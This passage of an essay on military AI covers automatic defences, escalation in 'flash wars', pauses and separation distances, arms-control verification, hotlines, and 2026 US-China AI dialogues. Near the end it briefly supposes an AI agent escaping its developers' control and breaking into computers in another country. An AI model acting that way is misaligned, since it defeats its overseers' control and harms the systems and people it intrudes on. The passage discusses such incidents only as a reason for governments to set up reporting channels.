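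Automatic defences can give leaders more time to decide. If interceptors can protect an air base for 20 minutes, its commander doesn't have to launch his aircraft in the first five to save them. Systems like Phalanx also stay on their own ships and shoot at incoming weapons, so they give the other side's software little to react to. These are good reasons to automate interception, but they don't apply to automatic counter-attacks. Even good defences can alarm an opponent, who may fear that the defended country will feel free to strike first.

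Advocates can also argue that faster information corrects mistakes. In June 1980, a comparison with NORAD's own screens helped expose the false missile alarm, and software could make such comparisons within seconds. Scharre adds that better surveillance makes surprise attacks harder to prepare. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States detected the build-up and shared its intelligence with its allies.

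These benefits depend on independent and honest data. Scharre cites VRYAN, a Soviet computer system of the 1980s meant to estimate the likelihood of an American surprise attack. KGB officers supplied its reports, and because their superiors rewarded them for finding information, they sent in worthless material. A faster computer would only have processed that material sooner. *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* (Ariga, 2026) describes a modern version of the risk. A missile warning on the Korean Peninsula would pass through several automated layers before it reached a person, and each layer speeds up the warning but also gives attackers another place to interfere.

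### Pauses, distance and hotlines

Scharre considers a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic and would like something like the market's circuit breakers, though he doesn't know how to impose a speed limit on war. A country could build a circuit breaker into its own weapons. After, say, a minute of fighting (12 moves in the earlier example), its software could stop attacking and only intercept incoming attacks until a person decides what to do.

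Such a limit can help even if only one side adopts it. Suppose Red answers every attack with 130 per cent of the attack's strength and Blue answers with 70 per cent. Each pair of moves multiplies the violence by 1.3 × 0.7, or 0.91, so the exchange shrinks. But Blue takes more damage than it inflicts, and an enemy who learns the rule can exploit it. The limit is therefore best suited to crises and accidental clashes. In a war that both sides have chosen to fight, commanders would probably switch it off.

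Keeping autonomous weapons apart also gains time. Two drone swarms flying towards each other at 50 metres a second need to start 60 kilometres apart to leave ten minutes before they meet. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, which would leave about 22 minutes. A missile flying at 300 metres a second would cross it in about seven minutes. Distance also offers no protection against cyberattacks. Still, the other side can check distance more easily than human approval, because radar and satellites can show where a drone is but not whether it waits for permission.

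That difficulty weakens most agreements about software. Altmann and Sauer point out that an autonomous drone may look identical to a remotely controlled one, and that its owner could change the software back minutes after an inspection. They reject a moratorium because it would be too easy to break, and a code of conduct because it would not reduce the strategic risk. They also doubt that leading countries would agree to limit how swarms interact. They prefer a binding ban, with tamper-resistant records in each weapon that investigators could examine after a suspected breach. Such a ban might discourage cheating, but it would not stop an exchange already under way.

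Agreements on behaviour are more modest. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, that would give countries a forum for sharing information about how they use such systems. A wargame by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, described by Breaking Defense, found that safety rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft were worth adopting even if China refused them or broke its promise. In the earlier game's terms, following them is the better choice whatever the other side does. However, these rules are about avoiding collisions, and following them means giving up much less military advantage than waiting for approval to fire.

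A hotline lets a government explain that an attack was an accident. In a flash war, a call that takes ten minutes to arrange would come 120 moves late, so a hotline works best with an automatic pause. The other government also has to believe the explanation, which is difficult if its own sensors show a real attack.

### Talks between the United States and China

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not cover the conventional clashes that might lead to that decision.

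The talks of 2026 are broader but concern weapons only indirectly. The Chinese newspaper Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations in September. After a summit later that month, they agreed to continue the talks in what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," which Berkowitz reported would meet by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry also announced a channel for AI-related incidents.

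The two sides still had to decide which incidents to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China analyst Paul Triolo suggests an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely reason to report. Each government would need its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

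In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, where Trump was due to meet Xi (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). The Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes him as expecting an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The incident channel could help if an AI agent escaped its developers' control and the other government had hours to decide whether the intrusion was deliberate. It would help after two swarms had begun to fire only if their owners had also programmed them to stop firing under certain conditions.
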